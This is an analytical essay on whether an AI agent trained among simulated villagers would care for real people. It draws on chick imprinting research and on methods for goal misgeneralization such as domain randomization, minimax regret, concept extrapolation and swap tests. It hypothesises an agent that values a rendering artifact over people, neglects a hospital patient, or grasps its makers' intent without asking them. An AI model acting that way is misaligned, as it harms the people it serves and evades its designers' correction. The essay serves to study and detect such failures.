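According to *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks*, chicks can in principle imprint visually on any kind of object, though they are drawn to red things, things that move by themselves, and face-like patterns. Johnson, Horn and Morton explain this with two processes. The first is an innate preference, which a mild disturbance such as handling must first switch on. Chicks with no experience of hens will then approach a stuffed jungle fowl, mainly because of its head and neck. The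 second is learning. Once the preference has brought a chick close to an object, the chick learns what that particular object looks like.

The innate preference is crude. McCabe reports that chicks will also approach a stuffed duck, or a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, chicks approached points of light that moved like a hen, but also points that moved like a cat. A crude preference is usually good enough in nature, because the animal beside a newly hatched chick is nearly always its mother.

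So an animal with a normal social drive can attach to a fake if its early world contains one. The innate preference doesn't prevent this, because it only helps the chick choose among the things it meets, and a laboratory chick may meet just one. The simulated village differs from these experiments because villagers have a lot in common with real people, whereas the red box has almost nothing in common with a hen. A closer test would be to imprint chicks on a hen with an artificial blue patch, then make them choose between an ordinary hen and a box with the patch.

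Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues (2021) say in *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* that chicks recognise artificial parents mainly by colour. An AI that learned to recognise people in a similar way might not recognise the man without a sheen. Ducklings can also learn much more abstract features. McCabe describes ducklings that imprinted on a pair of objects with the same shape. When they later chose between two pairs of new objects, they preferred the pair whose shapes matched.

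Imprinting is also a poor model of kindness. A chick stays near its mother because being alone is dangerous, and the experiments measure only how close it stays. An agent with this kind of attachment to the man in the hospital might sit beside his bed all day without bringing him water.

A chick also needs to find its own mother, and attention to small details helps it do so. After four 50-minute sessions with a stuffed fowl, chicks preferred it to another stuffed fowl they hadn't seen before. The village's makers don't want this attention to small details in an agent that should care about everybody. Imprinting may therefore lead us to overestimate how easily an agent's concern for others would attach to a detail.

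### When the parent changes

*Parental behavior and newborn attachment in birds* describes imprinting as irreversible. For artificial parents, at least, this is too strong.

Lemaire and colleagues kept each chick alone in a small arena with a screen at each end. On the first day, the screens showed either a blue cube or a green hourglass. For the next two days they showed a pink cylinder. The researchers then put the first object on one screen and the cylinder on the other for three days. On average, the chicks spent 63 percent of their time near the cylinder. But only 10 of the 31 chicks clearly preferred it. Three preferred the first object, and 18 had no clear preference.

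Other chicks were raised the same way but then chose between their first object and an unfamiliar one. Those that had started with the blue cube spent 83 percent of their time near it, though they hadn't seen it for two days. Those that had started with the green hourglass spent 42 percent of their time near it, which is not clearly different from chance. So at least for the blue cube, the new attachment had formed alongside the old one instead of replacing it. The game-playing agents trained on two targets likewise kept some value for the first.

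Longer exposure to the first object made the attachment steadier. After one day with the green hourglass, chicks spent 65 percent of their time near it on the first day of testing, but two days later this had fallen to 52 percent, perhaps because they were becoming attached to the other object. After three days with either the hourglass or the cube, chicks spent 69 percent of their time near it, and this didn't change over three days of testing.

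Two further results are more directly about leaving an artificial world. McCabe reports that later social rearing weakened chicks' preference for the red box or blue cylinder they had imprinted on. Lemaire and colleagues cite older experiments in which chicks that started with a live hen didn't switch to a later object. Attachment to real animals thus seems firmer than attachment to artificial objects, which counts against premise 5.

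However, the reason may be that a hen suits the chick's innate preferences better than a box does. Lemaire and colleagues think chicks stayed more attached to the blue cube than to the green hourglass because they are innately more attracted to blue. If the village's artists gave everyone larger eyes and brighter smiles than real people have, the simulated people might suit the agent's detectors better than the patients do, and the agent would then be more firmly attached to the village.

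The chicks also could not choose what they were shown. For two days, their screens showed only the pink cylinder, whereas an agent in a hospital could spend its time elsewhere.

### Chicks raised on screens

Justin Wood and Samantha Wood, of Indiana University, have gone further and controlled nearly everything that chicks see. (Neither is the Wood whose team trained networks on rendered faces.) In their method, *controlled rearing*, a chick hatches in darkness and then lives alone in a chamber with a monitor on each of two walls. The only objects it sees are on the monitors. A computer tracks the chick's movements day and night.

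*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. For a week, each chick saw a single virtual object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, the chick had to choose between that object, usually seen from a new angle, and an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. The unfamiliar object appeared from the angle the chick was used to, so on most trials it matched the chick's past experience better, pixel by pixel, than the familiar object did.

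*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that 87 percent of the chicks still recognised their object across the new views. Evidently, a brain can grow up seeing only computer graphics and still form more than a shallow idea of what it has seen. But the chicks took their tests on the same monitors, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have responded to a solid object.

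Chicks raised with virtual objects need those objects to move smoothly to develop normal object recognition. Wood (2016), in *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, raised some chicks with virtual objects that moved smoothly and others with objects that didn't. The first group learned to recognise colours, shapes, and which colour went with which shape, while the second was severely impaired at all three. *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience With Temporally Smooth Objects* reports that chicks raised with an object that didn't move smoothly were worse at telling it from others and at recognising it from new angles.

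*A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* compared how chicks did with abrupt and smooth motion. Its objects jumped between three views at one image per second, covering 30 degrees, while the earlier experiment had shown the same objects at 24 images per second over 60 degrees. Chicks did better with the smooth version, but the difference was only borderline significant (F = 4.239, p = 0.05). The smooth version also showed more of the object, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of motion.

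The style of drawing also matters. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* reports three experiments in which chicks learned to recognise virtual objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

These artifacts affected everything alike, so their equivalents in the village couldn't gain value by marking people. But the chick experiments show that such artifacts can still damage the concepts a learner forms. If villagers jerked from place to place, the agent might never form a sound concept of a person. Its care would then have to attach to something simpler, and the sheen would be a good candidate. This last step is a guess, since the experiments tested only what chicks recognised.

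### Impossible physics

Some false lessons don't affect chicks at all. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) studied the expectation that an object continues to exist, and stays on a continuous path, when out of sight.

In their first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with one virtual object that was never hidden. In the tests that followed, two virtual screens rose from the floor when a chick approached the object, and the object went behind one of them and stayed there for two minutes. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen. In a harder version, a screen slid in front of the object and carried it to one side, and seven of the eight still succeeded.

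In the second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world with impossible physics, where the object went behind one screen and always reappeared from behind the other. They saw this thousands of times over four days. Four more chicks grew up with normal physics. In the tests, all eight went to the screen the object had gone behind. If the first four had learned the rule of their own world, they would have gone to the other screen.

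Eight chicks is a small number, but hundreds of automated trials with each one make a fluke unlikely. The finding of no effect applies only to jumps that were hidden from the chicks. Wood and colleagues note that chicks do develop impaired object permanence if they can see an object moving along a broken path.

Wood and colleagues suggest that the expectation forms inside the egg. Before the eyes work, waves of activity cross the retina in compact patches that move along continuous paths, much as objects do. A learning rule that links events close together in time could form the expectation from these waves, and a critical period could then protect it from change. In *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, Byrnes proposes another explanation. A fixed circuit in the brainstem may keep track of where something worth approaching was last seen, without learning anything. If so, the rest of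 the chick's brain might even have learned the false rule while the reflex determined where the chick went.

An ordinary network has neither mechanism, but engineers could try to copy either one, by training an agent on simple moving patterns before it enters the village or by writing the tracking circuit themselves. The experiment is good evidence that a brain can resist a consistent falsehood in its early world, but a brain-like AI would benefit only if somebody built in that resistance.

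The chicks raised in the impossible world didn't come to accept that objects teleport, but they did take a computer-generated object as a companion. They chose the correct screen because they wanted to be near that object. Evolution seems to have fixed much of what chicks expect about how objects move, while leaving it fairly open which object they follow. The village agent's care would be at risk if who counts as a person were open in the same way.

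### Machines in the same chambers

The Woods' group has also put artificial learners into virtual copies of the chambers, which makes the comparison with chicks fairer than usual because both have the same surroundings. Pak and colleagues raised 312 reinforcement-learning agents this way. Each had a simple virtual body, a camera and a small network, and was rewarded only for novelty, which the researchers measured in three ways. After a million steps, the researchers froze the networks and gave the agents the same tests as the chicks.

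| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near the familiar object rather than a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21 percent of the agents reliably went to the wrong object, the one that looked more like what they had seen before. This is close to the argument's prediction that an agent raised with one thing will later prefer something that looks like it on the surface. Chicks with the same view of the world mostly didn't do this.

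The agents also differed from one another far more than the chicks did, even though the agents all had the same design. Pak and colleagues speculate that biological development keeps learning within useful bounds. Cannell's plan to test designs in a simulation would work better on learners like the chicks, because one individual's good behavior would better predict another's.

Still, these agents "imprinted" only in a weak sense. A chick has an evolved drive to stay with a companion and an innate preference for certain kinds of companion. The agents preferred new images, and probably went to the moving object because the blank walls offered so few. The comparison can't show how much of the gap between chicks and agents would close if the agents had a chick's drive and innate preference.

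Poor vision may not be the main problem. Pandey and colleagues trained networks without labels on 10,000 images recorded by a virtual camera that moved around each chamber. To test what the networks had learned, the researchers trained a simple readout to tell the two objects apart. Across five learning methods, the readout correctly identified the objects from new angles 68.5 to 82.6 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. A smaller network reached 88.9 percent with one of these methods, up from 60.1 percent before training.

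So the chamber provides enough information to learn what the object looks like from new angles. The agents mostly failed to act on it, much as the networks trained on bird photographs had learned about birds but based their answers on the background. The parallel isn't exact, because the agents had only two visual layers while Pandey's networks had at least ten, and the readout got labels that neither chicks nor agents received. But Pak and colleagues also suspect the parts that handle memory and decisions rather than the visual system, because similar networks learned the right features in these chambers in earlier work.

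### Faces, moving shapes and farm animals

The research on chicks led to the discovery of a similar preference in human babies. In *Born Knowing*, Vallortigara writes that newborn humans and chicks are attracted to three dark or light blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth inside a rough outline of a head, but show little interest in the same pattern upside down. McCabe reports that the two-process account now covers human faces too. An innate preference, called Conspec, directs a baby's attention to faces, and the baby then learns what particular faces look like through a second process, called Conlern.

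A detector this crude should still work well after the move from a village to a hospital, because a cartoon, a rendered villager and the man with the broken hip all have three blobs in the right places, whatever the skin shader does. The second process is the weak point, because it learns from whatever faces the baby meets, and in the village those would all have the sheen.

Lemaire (2022), in *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion*, notes that human adults also usually perceive social interaction and goals when objects move in response to one another. Quail chicks imprint more strongly on objects whose movements depend on the chicks' own. These findings would favour the man, because he answers when the agent speaks to him. They also support Cannell's view that an agent used to realistic villagers would recognise real people as thinking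 beings.

But people who readily see a mind in a moving triangle can be unmoved by an animal that plainly has one. The people who run the factory farms in Byrnes's example know that pigs have faces, make noises when hurt and try to get away, and some of them may adore their dogs. Evolution gave these people their innate detectors, they grew up among real people and animals, and they have had every chance to notice that pigs suffer.

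Human evidence therefore makes it less likely that the agent would mistake the man for an object, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the agent would help him. If an agent from the village ignored a patient in a future test, its makers also couldn't assume that a simulator artifact was to blame, because humans raised without such artifacts also exclude some creatures from their concern.

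## Preventing and detecting the error

The village's makers could try to prevent the mistake by changing the simulator, by bringing some of the real world into the agent's childhood, or by changing how the agent learns. They could also test for it before connecting the agent to the robot. Most of these methods already exist, but engineers developed them for systems such as robots that open doors and agents that look for cheese.

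### Domain randomization

Domain randomization varies the simulator during training. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea back to at least 1997, when Jakobi proposed completely randomizing the aspects of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomizing those that do.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied this to a network that locates a simple object, such as a cone or a cube, on a table. For each training image, they changed the lights, the camera position, the clutter on the table, and the colour or pattern of every surface. They hoped that with enough variety, the network would treat the real world as one more variation, so they didn't try to make the images realistic.

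On images of a real table, the network located objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. A robot using the network picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Colour never predicted which object was the target, so the network had to rely on shape and size.

Leaving out one kind of variation in training could cause a large error that designers would miss if they tested only with an object by itself. Removing clutter from the training images raised the error for an object alone on the real table only from 1.3 to 1.5 centimetres, but raised it from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres when other objects were beside it.

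The method is now routine in robotics. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a humanoid robot to open doors entirely in simulation. They varied the materials, hinges, handles and lighting, using 5,233 backdrops for the lighting. On real doors, the robot succeeded 83 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for experts operating it remotely. In a separate comparison of training settings, success varied by door type, from 5 to 20 percent without visual randomization and from 81 to 86 percent with full visual randomization.

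It is hard to know in advance which variations will matter. In a simulated test in *VLK* (2026), varying the lighting raised a humanoid's success at walking from 41 to 87 percent, while varying camera positions raised it only to 48. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), however, varying camera position and table height helped most. Tobin and colleagues found that adding noise to their images made almost no difference, but a combination of noise, blur and similar changes greatly improved the network Wood and colleagues trained to find facial landmarks.

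### Randomizing the villagers

By Jakobi's rule, the village's makers should randomize the sheen completely and cries of pain only slightly, because real people also cry out. To break the link between the sheen and people, they have to put it on people and on other things equally often. Giving each villager a different skin shader isn't enough if wells and pots never have one, because having any skin shader would still distinguish people from objects.

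The earlier toy calculation shows how much this helps. When 2 percent of villagers lacked the sheen, the agent took about 1,220 steps to value someone without it at 0.9. Suppose instead that there are as many pots as villagers, rescuing a pot earns nothing, and a coin toss decides whether each one gets the sheen. The matrix of average products then has rows (0.5, 0.75) and (0.75, 4.5), with eigenvalues of about 4.64 and 0.36. The slow direction is now 13 times slower than the fast one, instead of 545 times, and the agent reaches 0.9 in about 61 steps.

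The makers could vary other artifacts too. They could use many *rigs* (the skeletons that move characters' bodies), with walks recorded from many people. They could mix voices from several speech synthesizers with recordings of real speakers. They could also raise the agent in several villages, each built with a different engine, so that no engine's way of drawing skin would appear in every village.

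Designers vary only what they think of, though. Current tools for training robots list these factors explicitly. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), the lowest of three presets changes textures and lighting, the middle one adds cameras and the shading of materials, and the highest adds clutter, lens distortion and the robot's colour. In *InstructMove* (2026), each task specifies which factors to randomize. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures, and reports that its designers chose the ranges to cover plausible variations and did little tuning.

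An engineer who has never noticed that all the villagers blink at the same interval won't put blinking on the list. Changing engines would remove some unlisted artifacts, but not those the engines share. For example, artists working with different engines might buy the same library of recorded walks, or have every character wait for others to finish speaking.

### Real footage and its labels

The makers could also show the agent real people while it grows up. Byrnes tentatively suggests using video, which people can label beforehand and the agent can watch at high speed. The agent might, for example, get a reward whenever it paid attention to a character labelled as happy, though Byrnes admits that this sounds stupid. If the agent had human-like social instincts, the labels could instead mark which characters deserve admiration, because people tend to adopt the values of those they admire.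 Byrnes doesn't know whether any of this would work.

Real footage would show the agent people without the simulation's sheen. But the agent could learn to care about shiny neighbours and people on screens, and still not care about the man in the hospital, who is neither shiny nor on a screen. It also can't help anyone in a recording, so it never has to give anything up for them.

Somebody would also have to supply the labels for caring, because a renderer can supply the position of a mouth but not how much a stranger's pain should matter. Human labellers can mark a woman in a video as happy, but they will miss a patient who hides his pain, and they may label an actor as hurt when he isn't. They also decide whose feelings to label, so if they label people and ignore dogs, the agent may learn to ignore dogs too.

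Even a correct label doesn't determine what the agent learns to value. If the agent is thinking about the woman's laugh when the reward arrives, it may come to value laughter. The makers would have to know what the agent was thinking about, as well as what was happening in the video.

### Refitting the value function

Kirichenko and colleagues greatly improved their bird networks by retraining only the last layer. The makers of the village could similarly keep the agent's concepts unchanged and refit its value function on a few real cases.

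As in the earlier toy calculation, examples of real patients would teach the agent to value them but would not remove its attachment to the sheen. To do that, the makers would also need examples of the sheen without a person, such as shiny mannequins labelled 0, which would be easy to make in the simulator.

But a real value function has far more weights than the two in the toy calculation. With 1,000 weights and 50 labelled cases, many different settings of the weights would fit all 50. If every patient in those cases wore a hospital gown, the refitted value function could assign value to the gowns instead of the patients.

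Refitting also requires the agent to have a good concept of a person. It probably wouldn't have helped the CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues studied, whose internal features didn't seem to represent the coin. In an agent with a mistuned detector, missing rewards could also gradually undo the correction.

### An agent that asks which goal was meant

An agent could also learn to recognise when its experience fits more than one goal. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Like the agents that ignored the coin, ACE first trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without any reward information, and saved what it saw during the first 50 time steps.

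The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A human could look at one typical image for each candidate and choose the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

On 50,000 further levels, ACE got the coin 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 59.1 percent for an ordinary agent and 55.5 percent for a simple program that kept running and jumping to the right. A "prudent" version of ACE, which received no human answer and pursued the average of the two candidates, got it 65.4 percent of the time.

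The prudent version would lead the agent to help the man in the hospital if it had only two candidates. Helping him is worth 1 if people matter and 0 if the sheen matters, so the average is 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 that the agent assigns to recharging its battery. But if it had ten candidates, and nine of them depended on details he lacks, the average would be 0.1 and the agent would recharge its battery first. Ten candidates would be manageable if a human chose among them, provided that the right one was included.

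ACE still needs experience of the new setting. It received no rewards in the new levels, but it saw coins away from the end wall and then practised in those levels. The village agent would likewise have to look around the hospital before it could learn that shiny skin and people are different things, and it might do irreversible harm first. ACE is also proprietary, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how it finds its candidates.

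A very capable agent might notice the ambiguity without a special algorithm, since scientists routinely look for observations that would separate two explanations. But it would also have to want what its makers meant. If it already valued the sheen, it could understand the ambiguity and still have no reason to ask them about it.

### Searching for the worst case

An agent's *regret* in a level is the best possible score there minus the agent's own score. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in 1 percent of levels, and an agent always runs to the wall. If it scores 0 in those levels and 1 in the rest, its average score is a nearly perfect 0.99, but its worst regret is 1, the highest possible.

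*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses this difference to prove two results. Training for a high average score can produce an agent with the wrong goal if the levels that separate the two goals are rare enough. Training that comes within a small margin of minimizing the worst regret prevents this, because the agent then scores within that margin of the best possible on any mix of levels the simulator can produce.

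To approximate this in practice, a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and has the agent train on more of them. In one of the paper's test worlds, a mouse looks for cheese that nearly always lies on a dish, much as the sheen nearly always comes with a villager. With ordinary domain randomization, the mouse learned the right goal if the cheese and the dish were apart in about 1 percent of levels. In two other worlds, the right and wrong goals had to be separated in about 10 percent of levels, whereas 2 percent was enough in CoinRun. Training with the most advanced adversary was highly robust against learning the wrong goal in all three worlds, even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals.

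That adversary had an unrealistic advantage because it knew the best possible score in every level. When it had to estimate those scores from experience, it did worse than ordinary randomization in the most complicated world.

An adversary in the village would look for villagers whom the agent neglects, and it wouldn't need to be told about the sheen, which is an advantage over a list of things to randomize. But if the code gives every face the sheen, the adversary can't find a villager without it. The guarantee covers only situations the simulator can produce, and the simulator can't produce the hospital.

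The proof also assumes that the reward is reliable in levels where the goals call for different behavior. If the smile detector depended on the sheen, the agent would get no reward for helping a villager without the sheen. Ignoring him would then produce no regret, so the adversary would choose other levels.

### Features that work everywhere

Another group of methods trains a learner in several environments and favours features that predict the right answer in the same way in all of them. But a 2020 study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that, on images, various methods for generalizing to new conditions hardly beat ordinary training.

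The toy calculation suggests one reason. If the sheen has size 3 in every engine, weights of 0.1 on behaviour and 0.3 on the sheen predict reward perfectly in all of them. The sheen therefore looks as dependable as behaviour, and the method has no grounds for rejecting it. Now suppose that the sheen has size 3 in one engine and size 2 in another. A perfect fit requires

w_m + 3w_s = 1 and w_m + 2w_s = 1

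which makes w_s equal to 0 and w_m equal to 1. Ordinary training would also get there, given enough time. A special method can still help when the data are noisy or training is short, but only if the makers have already built environments where the artifact differs.

### A swap test

If the makers suspect that the agent values a particular artifact, such as the sheen on simulated people, they can test for this before release. They can remove the sheen from some of the people, add it to some mannequins, and see which the agent helps.

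In each trial, the makers would put one figure in a ditch, in the same place and pose, and the agent would have to use battery charge to lift it out. They would increase the charge required until the agent stopped helping. They would also read the value function's estimate for each scene. To keep the test from becoming extra training, they should use copies of the agent with learning switched off. Before the trials, they should check that the agent can tell people from mannequins, for example by asking it to predict which figures will answer when spoken to.

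The numbers in this table are invented. They show the most battery charge, in percentage points, that an agent would give up to rescue each figure.

| | With the sheen | Without the sheen |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated person | 40 | 12 |
| Mannequin | 30 | 2 |

Removing the sheen lowers the figure by 28 points for both people and mannequins, while replacing a person with a mannequin lowers it by only 10. The agent cares about people a little, but it would give up more for a shiny mannequin than for a person without the sheen. If lifting the man in the hospital meant losing 20 points, it would probably leave him there. An agent that cared about people in the intended way might give up 40 points for either person and 2 for either mannequin.

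All four cells are necessary. If the shiny mannequin had scored 2 instead of 30, the agent would be using the sheen to decide which people matter, and makers who tested only mannequins would find nothing wrong.

An agent's behaviour might also not match its value function, as happened with the actor and the critic in CoinRun. Refitting the values wouldn't fix an agent that rated both people equally but still left one in the ditch out of habit.

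A person without the sheen is also unfamiliar, and the agent might hesitate for that reason alone. To check, the makers could give another villager an equally strange but irrelevant feature, such as green hair. If the agent's helping fell just as much, the problem might be caution about anything new. The makers should also test combinations of artifacts, since an agent might rely on the sheen or the walk, whichever was present. With 20 suspected artifacts there would be 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, so the makers could test only a sample.

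### If nobody knows about the artifact

Suppose the agent ignores the sheen and values a slight stiffness in how villagers hold their heads, which nobody has noticed. Simulated people with and without the sheen all have this stiffness, and the mannequins don't. The agent scores 40, 40, 2 and 2, and the makers wrongly conclude that it cares about people.

Testers could catch some of these mistakes without knowing which detail the agent values. If they added a simulated person built with an unfamiliar engine, many details would change at once. If the agent then helped less, they would know that something was wrong, but not which detail was responsible. The agent would still pass if it valued the way people hold their heads and the new engine reproduced that posture.

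A character controlled by a human's movements and voice would be a better check on movement and speech, but it would still have simulated skin. To change every detail at once, the makers need real people. They could put a weak robot in a room with volunteers who needed minor help, such as picking up a dropped book, and have somebody ready to switch it off. The trial would have to be long enough to reveal an agent whose kindness fades because its detectors don't respond to real faces. The makers couldn't use it to learn what the agent would give up in an emergency, because they shouldn't seriously injure a volunteer to find out.

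### Prosocial training that carries over

Researchers have some evidence that training an AI to behave well in one setting can improve its behaviour elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on synthetic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks. These conversations made up 5 percent of the training data in one phase of reinforcement learning. On 44 of 53 separate evaluations, this model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the decline was significant on 3.

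In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the rewards mattered by reusing the conversations from the main experiment but rewarding general helpfulness instead. The model showed no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, whereas it had improved on seven with the original rewards.

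This makes it more plausible that rewards for good behaviour can teach something broader than the details of the training examples. Other people had built many of the evaluations, so a quirk of the synthetic conversations is unlikely to explain all the gains. But the model had already learned from a great deal of human writing, which the village agent may not have. It also encountered people mostly as text in both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when an agent moves from simulated people to real ones.

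*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, looked more directly at helping that requires a sacrifice. In the study, 300 people played a version of *Overcooked*, a cooking game, in which another player had to walk further for onions. Participants could pass that player an onion, but doing so took time they could have used to make their own soup. They didn't know that the other player was a bot.

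The researchers then used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works out a reward function from behaviour, on two groups of participants. In the first round, White participants had shared 0.14 onions per soup and Latino participants 0.24. The learned reward functions reflected this difference, which persisted in six new kitchen layouts and carried over to a simulated task in which an agent with a regular income decided whether to give money to a poorer one.

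However, the researchers matched the features by hand to get from onions to money. They told the system that "other agent has onion" was a case of "other agent has the resource". The village agent would have to make a similar connection between a neighbour in the village and the man in the hospital by itself, and whether it would is the question in dispute. The study doesn't test this, because the recipients were computer-controlled in both the cooking game and the donation task.
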